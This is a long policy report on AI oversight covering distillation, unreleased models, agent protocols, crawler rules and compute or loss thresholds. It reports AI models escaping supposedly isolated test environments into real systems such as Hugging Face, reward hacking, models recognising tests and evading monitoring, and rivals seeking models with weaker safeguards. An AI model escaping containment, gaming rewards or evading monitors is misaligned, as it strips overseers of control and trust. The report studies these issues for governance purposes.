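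Both routes seem to have made cyberattacks cheaper. As of September 2026, attacks had not risen to match the record number of software repairs that summer, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The agency also said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. It didn't say how many attacks used resold access and how many used open models, which matters because providers can act only against resold access.

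### Copying a model through its own API

Rival developers can also use an API to copy some of a model's ability through distillation. Anthropic says seven Chinese companies did this to Claude without permission between February and August 2026. The table gives Anthropic's figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives daily averages.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
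|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May–July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May–July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group. Anthropic made these attributions itself, and it competes with the businesses it accuses. But OpenAI and Google have also reported attempts to distil their models.

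Distillation weakens oversight through the API because a provider's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it learned from contain little about either subject. If the developer publishes the copy's weights, an ability that was available only through an API becomes available to everyone. A provider that detects distillation early can limit how much a rival learns, but it can't take back the answers it has already given.

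### What companies do with unreleased models

AI companies also use models that customers can't access. Their staff test new models, and use them for programming and research, before the public knows they exist. This work runs on the company's own computers, so the company could monitor it as closely as it monitors customers. But no outsider can do so, which means the company would be checking itself.

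Internal testing can harm other people, as incidents in the summer of 2026 showed. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for a test and believed the test environment was isolated when the models broke into Hugging Face. Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. In its September assessment of four such incidents, Anthropic said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

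Rules about releasing a model do little to prevent this. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to show their most powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary and doesn't cover models that a company never releases. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that regulators pay too much attention to the terms of public release and too little to how companies contain and deploy their models.

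Withholding a model from the public can widen this gap. When Anthropic introduced Mythos in April, it said the model was too dangerous to release widely, and in September Mythos 5 was still unavailable to the general public. Withholding the model has kept many potential attackers from using it, but it also means fewer independent researchers can look for faults, while Anthropic's own staff can keep using it.

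The June order did apply inside the company, but only on the basis of nationality. Rozenshtein warned that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. When the controls ended, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and said its staff would work alongside the testers. That would let outsiders examine some unreleased models, though no law requires Anthropic to provide this access.

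### Objections about privacy

A provider's classifiers screen every customer without a court order, which police usually need to tap even one suspect's telephone. Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, and admitted that this policy hurt its relationship with them.

The threat report shows how much a provider can learn, sometimes about people who never chose to deal with it. Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Anthropic's model, Claude. One of those customers, probably connected to the Chinese military, was using footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to study one person's movements. The customer thought the footage was going to Moonshot's own model, Kimi, but Anthropic could read it and later described it publicly.

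Providers reply that they have to process the text anyway, and that they can't find careful offenders without keeping some records. The toxin research supports keeping records, because the classifier alone could not tell medicine from weapons. But this justifies only keeping the data, and doesn't settle what a company may do with the secrets it comes across. Customers who aren't satisfied can run an open-weight model privately, where the provider can't oversee them.

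### Objections from allied countries

The June order treated Britain and France the same as China. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight, and some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch". Access can also depend on how American officials view a particular company. Semafor reported that officials worried that Mythos had gone to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company.

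*Sovereign by necessity?* compares this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States, and China and Russia invested in theirs. Together, the three spent tens of billions of dollars.

Few countries could afford to do the same with the most advanced AI models. The paper instead recommends that they negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. Relying on open-weight models replaces some dependence on the United States with dependence on China, which makes many of the best ones and could stop its companies from publishing more. But neither government can switch off a copy that a country has already downloaded, so these models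 protect against a sudden loss of access.

### Objections about power in few hands

The order also showed how few people can decide who uses a powerful model. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, notes that British and American officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, and that the US government then shut it down within a day of a complaint from another company. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control "the fastest and least answerable instrument" available. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people saw the order as further punishment, while others thought a company that advertised its model as dangerous should have expected it.

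The companies have much of this power even when the government does nothing. At launch, Fable 5 was designed to give worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models. There may be a safety reason for that, but it also lets a leading company decide how much help its competitors get.

Anthropic and many of its critics want similar reforms. The company says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts, and Rozenshtein thinks Congress has to write the standards. Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale that rates bypasses by how much ability they unlock, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and find. A shared scale would make a decision like the one in June easier to predict and challenge, though these companies would be helping to write the test for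 their own products.

More competition would give each company less power over its customers but also make strict rules easier to avoid. Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5's hacking abilities and gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

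## Can protocols for AI agents become a point of oversight?

Agent protocols could give regulators useful records of what AI agents do, but so far only for agents whose operators choose to use them. An agent can now sign its visits to websites, and card companies can check who sent it before they take its payment. But an agent can also click through an ordinary web page in its owner's browser, where the shop may not be able to tell it from a person. Payment is the most promising place for oversight, because a bank has to approve any payment an agent makes by card.

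### How an agent buys a kettle

Suppose somebody asks an agent to buy a kettle for less than $50. A language model only produces text, so the application around it has to connect it to outside tools to make the purchase. Many applications do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, according to It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support*.

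An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a product search, and describes each one in a standard format. The model's output names a tool and fills in its inputs. The application sends this request to the server, which runs the tool and returns the results to the model. The application can log the request, ask the user to approve it, or refuse to send it. Whoever runs the server can also log or refuse it. But many servers run on the user's own computer, and then the company that hosts the model may be the only outside party with a record of the request.

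The agent next opens the shop's website. The agent's operator can sign the request using a standard called Web Bot Auth, which lets the shop check whose agent it is. The shop, or a security company working for it, can log the visit, limit how many pages the agent opens or turn it away.

Finally, the agent pays. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in October 2025 Visa and Mastercard worked with the security company Cloudflare to build the same kind of signature into their systems for agent payments, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced a month earlier, adds a "mandate", a signed record of what the user has allowed the agent to buy. If the agent picks an $80 kettle, the shop or the bank can check the price against the mandate and refuse the payment if the user hasn't allowed it.

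| Step | What somebody could log | Who could check or refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| The user gives the instruction | The request and the model's output | The company that serves the model |
| The model calls a tool through MCP | The tool, its inputs and its results | The application and the tool's operator |
| The agent visits the shop | The agent's operator, the page and the time | The shop or its security company |
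| The agent pays | The price, the shop and the user's permission | The shop, the card network and the bank |

The regulator isn't in this table because it takes no part in the purchase, so it would have to get the records from these companies. The bank has a record of the price but not of the conversation that led to the purchase, and the shop may not know who the customer is until the agent reaches the checkout.

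### Who runs the standards

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, set up the Agentic AI Foundation with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block (Agentic AI Foundation (2025)). The new foundation's eight top-level members also include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare, according to DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation*. It later announced 97 new members. The companies that sell agents therefore have a large say in how agents connect to other systems.

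Agent2Agent, or A2A, lets agents from different companies find each other and hand over tasks. A travel-booking agent might use it to request a seat from an airline's agent. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and how to contact it. Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later.

Neither foundation handles the messages that agents send. MCP is a shared format for those messages, not a central service that relays them. Proser's *The Linux Foundation Launches the Agentic AI Foundation* put the number of MCP servers at over 10,000 in December 2025. Each server's owner keeps its own records, or none. MCP therefore doesn't meet one of the conditions for a chokepoint, that few parties run it. A common format could still help a regulator, because one set of record-keeping rules could apply to thousands of different tools.

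The card networks are much closer to a chokepoint. They set the terms for every bank and shop that accepts their cards, and the banks already have to verify who their customers are.

### What a signature proves

Websites have usually recognised automated visitors by the names they give, which anybody can copy, or by their network addresses, which cloud customers share and exchange. Web Bot Auth, described in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), replaces these with a cryptographic signature. The agent's operator keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key on its website. Each request carries a signature, an expiry time and the address of the public key. The site receiving the request fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

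A valid signature proves that the request came from somebody who holds the key, but not that the operator is honest or that the user agreed to the purchase. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares this to knowing who is knocking without knowing whether to open the door. An operator banned by a shop can return with a new web address and key. Meunier and Major accept this because their protocol "targets honest clients" that want websites to recognise them.

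Someone who copies a signed request can also reuse its signature on the same website until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. If a thief steals the private key itself, the operator can only take down the public key and wait for websites to refresh their copies.

Google, OpenAI and Amazon all sign some of their agents' traffic, but Google calls its system experimental and advises websites to keep checking network addresses. Meta seems to have started signing requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October 2026. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a researcher at the security company DataDome noticed the change and said Meta was still signing relatively few requests.

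The IETF, the internet's standards body, has been slower than the companies. Its working group had planned to send a specification for approval in April 2026, according to IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, but adopted its main draft only on 1 September. After its first meeting, the group reported that it had no "clear view on the scope of the work" (IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*). The group's charter had already ruled out identifying the user, judging an agent's reputation and distinguishing unsigned agents from people, which are three of the things a regulator would most want.

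The group's founders also tried to avoid creating a chokepoint. An early *DRAFT Charter* stated that the design should not introduce any new "choke points" around identity, and the approved version commits the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks". A chokepoint may form anyway, because most websites that check signatures leave the work to a company that handles their incoming traffic, such as Cloudflare. Cloudflare proposed the protocol, employs one of the draft's two authors, and requires agent operators to register with it before it treats their traffic as verified. A small company whose agent was not verified could be shut out of a large part of the web.

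### IDs for individual agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching an identifier to an agent's actions, along with an "agent card" of further information. This would give an overseer much more than the operator's name. An investigator could trace an action to the agent, its user and the companies behind it, and a government could count how often agents work in risky settings without examining what each one does.

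In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI and colleagues propose giving an ID to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Millions of people may use the same model at once, so the model's name doesn't reveal which copy sent a fraudulent email. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that a fingerprint of the model's weights doesn't either, because every copy of a release has the same fingerprint. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most useful where an agent could have a large effect, for example when it moves money or contacts people.

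*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company with an existing legal identity, from certification, which gives some assurance about how the agent behaves, and the ID, which holds this information. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that combines a biometric check on the user with a cryptographic proof of which program is running. Unlike an ordinary signing key, the prototype would detect if someone swapped the approved program for another.

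These systems are still a long way from general use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in November 2025 that it was too early to know whether they would work at scale. A bigger difficulty is who would issue the IDs. A company can issue them to its own agents, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agents people run on their own machines have no such issuer, and nobody in an open network can force them to get an ID. An agent without a lasting ID can cheat one partner and approach the next under another name.

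### When the IETF refused to help with wiretaps

A government that wants more oversight through agent protocols may find that the standards body won't help. In 1999, some engineers working on internet telephone switches asked whether the IETF should add wiretap features, as telephone equipment makers did. Wired reported that the decision took four months and a "grim debate" (ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*). Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list on the question. At a meeting in Washington, many speakers opposed the idea and very few strongly supported it, though a sizable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands.

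The IETF (2000) published its refusal in May 2000 as RFC 2804. It argued that laws differ too much between countries for an international body to build them into its standards. It also argued that wiretap features would make protocols more complicated and therefore less secure, and that engineers knew of no way to tap messages encrypted end to end. The IETF took no moral position on wiretapping, and it encouraged companies that built such features to publish them so that others could look for faults.

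The IETF's refusal kept wiretapping out of the internet's common standards, but companies still built it into their equipment. Cisco, a leading maker of network equipment, published its own intercept design in October 2004, and the IETF's leaders attached a note pointing readers to the refusal. Fred Baker, who had chaired the IETF in 2000, co-wrote the design and later recommended it to network operators in *New Rules On Internet Wiretapping Challenged* (2005). Meanwhile, American industry bodies were writing intercept standards under the 1994 wiretap law.

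Signed agent traffic is easier to reconcile with the IETF's policy. RFC 2804 defines wiretapping as passing information to a third party without the knowledge of the sender or the recipient, and an operator knows that it is signing its agent's requests. Meunier and Major list "regulatory compliance" among the reasons to sign. But if a government wanted a secret copy of everything a suspect's agent sent, it would be asking for what the IETF turned down in 2000, and the IETF has become more hostile to surveillance since the Snowden disclosures.

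### How well crawlers obey robots.txt

Website owners can ask automated visitors to stay away from some or all of their pages by listing those pages in a text file called robots.txt, but the file doesn't block anybody. Search engines have generally obeyed it because their business depends on trust, according to Search Engine World's *Do AI assistants actually respect your robots.txt?*. Most website owners also wanted search engines to visit, because search engines sent them readers.

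AI answers send websites fewer visitors than ordinary search results do. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study of 900 American adults in March 2025, in which people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits when Google showed an AI summary, compared with 15 per cent when it didn't. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference. Websites have responded by restricting AI crawlers. Among the 2,000 websites that supplied the most text to three AI training collections, 26.5 per cent had restrictive rules in 2024, compared with 3.4 per cent of a random sample from the same collections (*Who sets the consent signal?* (2026)).

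The crawlers that gather training data for the best-known companies seem to follow the file's instructions. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) cites a test in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the non-profit archive Common Crawl all complied. But researchers who watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days found that bots complied less often when the rules were stricter, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file at all. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) notes that some apparent breaches come from impostors using a known crawler's name. With signatures, a website could show whether a visitor really was OpenAI's crawler.

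Compliance with robots.txt varies most among bots that fetch a page to answer a user's question. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, studied these bots on European websites in the first half of 2026. Some reached forbidden pages on about half of the sites whose robots.txt files named them, and others on under 15 per cent, according to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*. TollBit has a commercial interest in showing that robots.txt isn't enough. But companies openly disagree about what the file covers, and Google and Perplexity hold that it largely doesn't apply when a user asks for a page. Shopping agents also act for a user, so their operators can make the same argument.

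A company in the middle of the network can make such rules harder to ignore. Since October 2025, Cloudflare has shown its customers which crawlers request forbidden pages, who operates them and which rule they broke (Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025)). Customers can then block those crawlers.

### Agents that look like customers

An agent built into a browser doesn't need an agent protocol to use an online shop. It clicks the same links and fills in the same forms as its owner, so people can use it "whether the site wants them to or not", as the blog Educated Guesswork puts it. Similar bypasses have weakened other chokepoints, and this one is available from the start.

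In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, alleging that Perplexity's browser presented shopping by its AI agent as shopping by a person. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August 2026 because it thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's servers in breach of computer hacking laws (Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court considered the user to be the one who accesses the site, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. It left its ruling in place in September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

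The ruling concerned a temporary order and doesn't require Amazon to allow agents. That same month, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Muse runs on Meta's computers, which makes it easier to recognise than an agent running on the customer's own laptop.

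Amazon also has its own agent, which buys from other shops' websites for Amazon's customers. The Information reports that some of those shops suspect Amazon of scraping their product listings. If the largest shops admit only their own agents and those of chosen partners, many purchases will take place inside private systems that don't use the open standards. A regulator might not mind, since it could order the few large companies that would then hold most of the records to hand them over, but smaller companies would lose more.

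Services can also protect themselves without knowing whether a customer is a person. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) advises public services and businesses to check an agent's signature and permission where it has them, and to limit the action itself in every case. A bank could cap a transfer, ask the account holder to confirm it, send a receipt and allow time to undo it. These measures would work equally well against a hijacked agent, which may have a valid signature.

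### What an agent gains by identifying itself

Unidentified agents keep getting stuck on tests meant to keep out bots. Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots run into these tests even on the website of Walmart, which is a partner. Meta, Walmart, the payments company Stripe and others are now working on an open standard for how agents deal with businesses (ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026)). Meta apparently began signing Muse's requests about three weeks after Amazon blocked it. Meta hasn't said why, but Muse is not much use for shopping if stores block it.

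Shops have their own reasons to want identification. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) argues that most problems with agents, such as disputed orders, now fall on websites. A shop that blocks an agent because of one fraudster also loses every honest customer who uses it. Cloudflare therefore offers shops a "Hashed User ID", a code that lets them act against a single account behind a shared agent (Rijo, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, 2026). Cloudflare sells these controls, so it benefits if shops see agents as a problem. It has also announced a coalition to take the idea to standards bodies, but has not named the members.

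The rules on who pays for fraud could do more to encourage signing than any of this. When an online shop sends a customer through the bank's extra identity check, the bank generally bears the loss if the payment turns out to be fraudulent. Card networks could offer shops the same protection for payments by signed agents, but not for those by unsigned ones. More shops would then welcome signed agents, which would give more operators a reason to sign. SWIFT grew in a similar way, as each new bank made it more useful to the others.

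This only attracts agents that want to buy something by card. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay in digital currency, without a card network. Many of the most harmful things an agent could do also don't involve a payment or require a website's permission. For example, no shopping protocol would have recorded the break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026.

### Privacy

If every agent had to identify itself, companies and governments could build a detailed record of what people read, buy and ask about. Web Bot Auth limits this by identifying the agent's operator rather than its user, and Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a particular person. That protects somebody who shares an agent with millions of others, but it does less for a programmer who runs a private agent at home, because the operator and the user are the same person.

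Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way to check agents without identifying even their operators. An organisation they call an anchor vets operators and gives each approved one a credential. An agent can then prove to a website that it holds one of the anchor's credentials without revealing which. The website can limit how many requests each agent makes, but it can't link an agent's visits or block a particular operator. This anonymity would also make it harder for websites to favour large companies' agents over a newcomer's.

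Nobody can use these credentials to audit what an agent did, which is a drawback for a regulator. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge this and warn that a bot might collect several credentials if anchors issue them easily. Their design is an early draft that has had little security analysis.

Supporters of agent IDs reply that an agent can be linked to a person without making that person's name public, a point *Infrastructure for AI Agents* stresses. The operator could keep the name and reveal it only under a court order, much as a telephone company does with a subscriber's number. This is a good answer for payments, where the bank already knows the customer, but a weaker one for an agent that only reads public web pages, because limiting the number of requests would deal with most of the trouble it can cause. A company that recorded everything its users' agents did would also be as tempting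 a target as the telephone companies' wiretap systems.

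## How can rules be written to survive a change of technology?

A rule about a new technology goes out of date unless somebody has the power, the information and a reason to revise it. European law lets the Commission change the compute threshold. California requires a yearly review but leaves any change to its legislature. In autumn 2026, AI companies proposed new metrics that track some kinds of progress better than training compute does, but outsiders can't yet check most of them.

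### When a rule relies on the wrong measurement

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains in general terms how rules like the old limits on computer speed fail. Lawmakers often can't measure what they care about, so they write the rule around a proxy that is easier to identify. Governance misspecification occurs when the proxy fails to serve the rule's purpose. The term comes from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI tried to train a program to win a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to drive in circles collecting the same bonuses without finishing the race.

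A rule that defines a technology wrongly can cover too little or too much. In 1992 Congress put a royalty on digital audio recorders, expecting people to copy music onto digital tape, and left out recordings stored on computer drives. The Ninth Circuit later held that an early MP3 player was exempt because it copied its music from a computer. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it.

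California's SB 53 aims to reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident. It uses 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute as a proxy for models that might pose these risks, so it misses some of Anthropic's leading models and would cover a mediocre model whose developer had wasted that much compute.

The law also uses injury as a proxy for a serious loss of control, which is why OpenAI didn't have to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. An escape that hurts nobody can be just as good a warning. The injury proxy was a poor choice from the start, rather than one that became less accurate over time, and updating the compute threshold wouldn't fix it.

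The paper recommends that lawmakers state a rule's purpose in its text, regularly review whether the proxy still works, and make the rule quick to change. A stated purpose helps a judge interpret an unclear word, but it does little for a number, since no judge can read 10²⁶ as 10²⁵.

### Updating the number

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to keep up with technological changes, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

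SB 53 instead requires California's Department of Technology to assess each year whether the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit, and to recommend changes to the legislature. The first assessment is due by 1 January 2027. In early December 2026 it was unclear whether the department had finished this assessment, or whether the Commission had used its power under Article 51(3).

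The Commission can change the number but has no deadline for doing so, whereas California has a deadline but its department can't change anything. American agencies also often treat reviews as a formality, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*.

American agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and wait 30 days after publishing the final version before it takes effect. They can sometimes move faster by issuing a rule first and taking comments later, as the Commerce Department did with AI chips. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to fit under the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day".

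The definition of training compute may need updating as well as the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring it. Most published estimates cover only the final run of the first training stage. The EU also counts compute used for later training and to produce artificial training data, so the same model can have two quite different totals.

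### Designating a model by its abilities

The EU's threshold is a rebuttable presumption. A developer whose model passes it, or will pass it, has two weeks to notify the Commission and can argue for an exception. Below the threshold, the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size and training data, its test results, its autonomy and the number of people who use it.

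The Commission can designate models that fall below the compute threshold, so a badly chosen threshold does less damage. For example, it could designate a distilled model trained with too little compute to reach the threshold.

However, the Commission has to find out about such a model first, and developers don't have to notify it of models below the threshold. The criteria also include proxies. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. But a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately doesn't need to register with anybody. Tests are better evidence of danger, but a model can fail a test and later succeed when a customer gives it more inference compute.

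### Regulating the company

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed a different approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would apply the rules to the companies that develop the most advanced AI rather than to individual models. These companies could be identified, for example, by their annual spending on AI research. Training methods change every few months, but the list of companies that can spend $1 billion a year on research changes slowly. A regulator could also examine a company's security and its use of unreleased models, which rules about released models don't cover.

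Parts of SB 53 could survive a change of technology. Its revenue test counts a developer's affiliates, and developers above the revenue threshold must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But the company rules cover only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would cover nobody if every developer stayed below that level.

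A company's size is also a proxy. A revenue test misses a start-up that spends investors' money but has no sales. A spending test catches that start-up but misses a small team that copies a large company's model, and as training gets cheaper, more small teams will be able to build something dangerous. Entity-based rules therefore suit the period in which new abilities appear first at a few rich companies, but provide little guidance on what to do once those abilities spread.

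### Defining a duty by function

A law can also define a service by what it does for people. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 defines a telecommunications service as one offered to the public for a fee "regardless of the facilities used". The same duties can then apply whether the service runs over copper, cable or radio.

Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) draws on that law to argue that AI rules should focus on how powerful companies behave, since lawmakers tend to define future technology in terms of what exists today. It proposes that an expert agency require companies to offer access to computing power and models on fair terms, subject to safety and national security, and then oversee the results. It acknowledges that the 1996 Act didn't produce the competition Congress hoped for, because telephone and cable companies merged into a few giants. The proposal also mainly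 addresses market power, and giving more companies access to a powerful model may help competition but make misuse harder to control.

Functional definitions avoid naming a technology, but people can disagree about which function a service performs. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 has separate categories for telecommunications and information services, and broadband fits both descriptions. The FCC called cable broadband an information service in 2002, reclassified broadband as telecommunications in 2015, and reversed itself in 2017 and again in 2024. A federal appeals court rejected the 2024 change in January 2025. The statute's wording could still be applied to broadband, but companies spent two decades not knowing which duties they would have.

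AI agents could cause similar arguments. A rule might require records from anyone who "makes payments on a customer's behalf", whatever kind of software they use. A court would then have to decide whether the rule applies to the company that built the agent, the company that serves the model, or the customer who runs the agent.

### Several levers instead of one

Governments can also combine several controls, since every control has gaps. The EU AI Act partly does this. It regulates a tool that ranks job applicants because of how the tool is used, however little compute it took to train, and may separately regulate the general-purpose model inside it because of that model's abilities.

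Suppose four checks each miss half of the dangerous cases. If they fail independently, all four miss only one case in 16. But checks that rely on the same proxy fail together. California, New York and Illinois all set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, so a model trained with less escapes all three laws, and would escape the same law in ten more states. Chip controls, checks on API customers and checks on payments are more varied, although someone who runs a stolen or open-weight model at home without paying anyone avoids the last two.

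Independent inspection would add a different kind of check. A Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire outside evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Using several forms of oversight costs more than using one, and companies may have to give similar information to several agencies.

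### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in November 2026 that developers measure the result of early training instead of the compute used (Pachocki, 2026). They would share a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and before reinforcement learning. They would agree not to pass a certain level until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

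The measure is called pretraining loss, and lower is better:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, and a model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would score 0.69.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

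An advantage of a loss limit over a compute threshold is that it accounts for more efficient pretraining methods, which lower a model's loss without using more compute.

Loss is harder to compare between companies. Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which makes its loss per token look lower (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 104. The one that splits the passage into 130 tokens scores 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 160 scores 0.65. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Regulators could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily assemble a shared test. OpenAI currently tests its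 models on its own private code, which it keeps out of training so that they can't memorise the answers.

Cheating is a more serious problem. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never produces the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies might also change their training goal for honest reasons, which would make the old measure meaningless.

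### What Anthropic would measure instead

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's disclosure in his December reply but objected to using loss alone as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, in either Claude or OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate a model's minimum capability rather than its maximum.

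He also thinks a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks in which a model earns rewards. It also says Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to recent incidents.

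The proposal repeats the already doubtful assumption that larger pretraining runs are the path to greater ability. In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that AI laws relied on this assumption just as companies were turning to other methods. OpenAI's own figures support the warning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Loss then started falling again with GPT-5.3.

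A limit on pretraining loss would probably still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss and finds that newer ones improved about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If that held for closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining might put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

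Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because outsiders can't test models they have no access to.

| Measure | Who could check it | How it might drift |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | An auditor with a private test text and the model as it was before reinforcement learning | Later training adds more of a model's ability |
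| Overall ability | Outside testers with access to unreleased models | Models get full marks, or recognise a test and behave differently |
| Ability to evade monitoring | Testers who can also examine the company's monitoring system | The company changes the monitor, so old results no longer apply |
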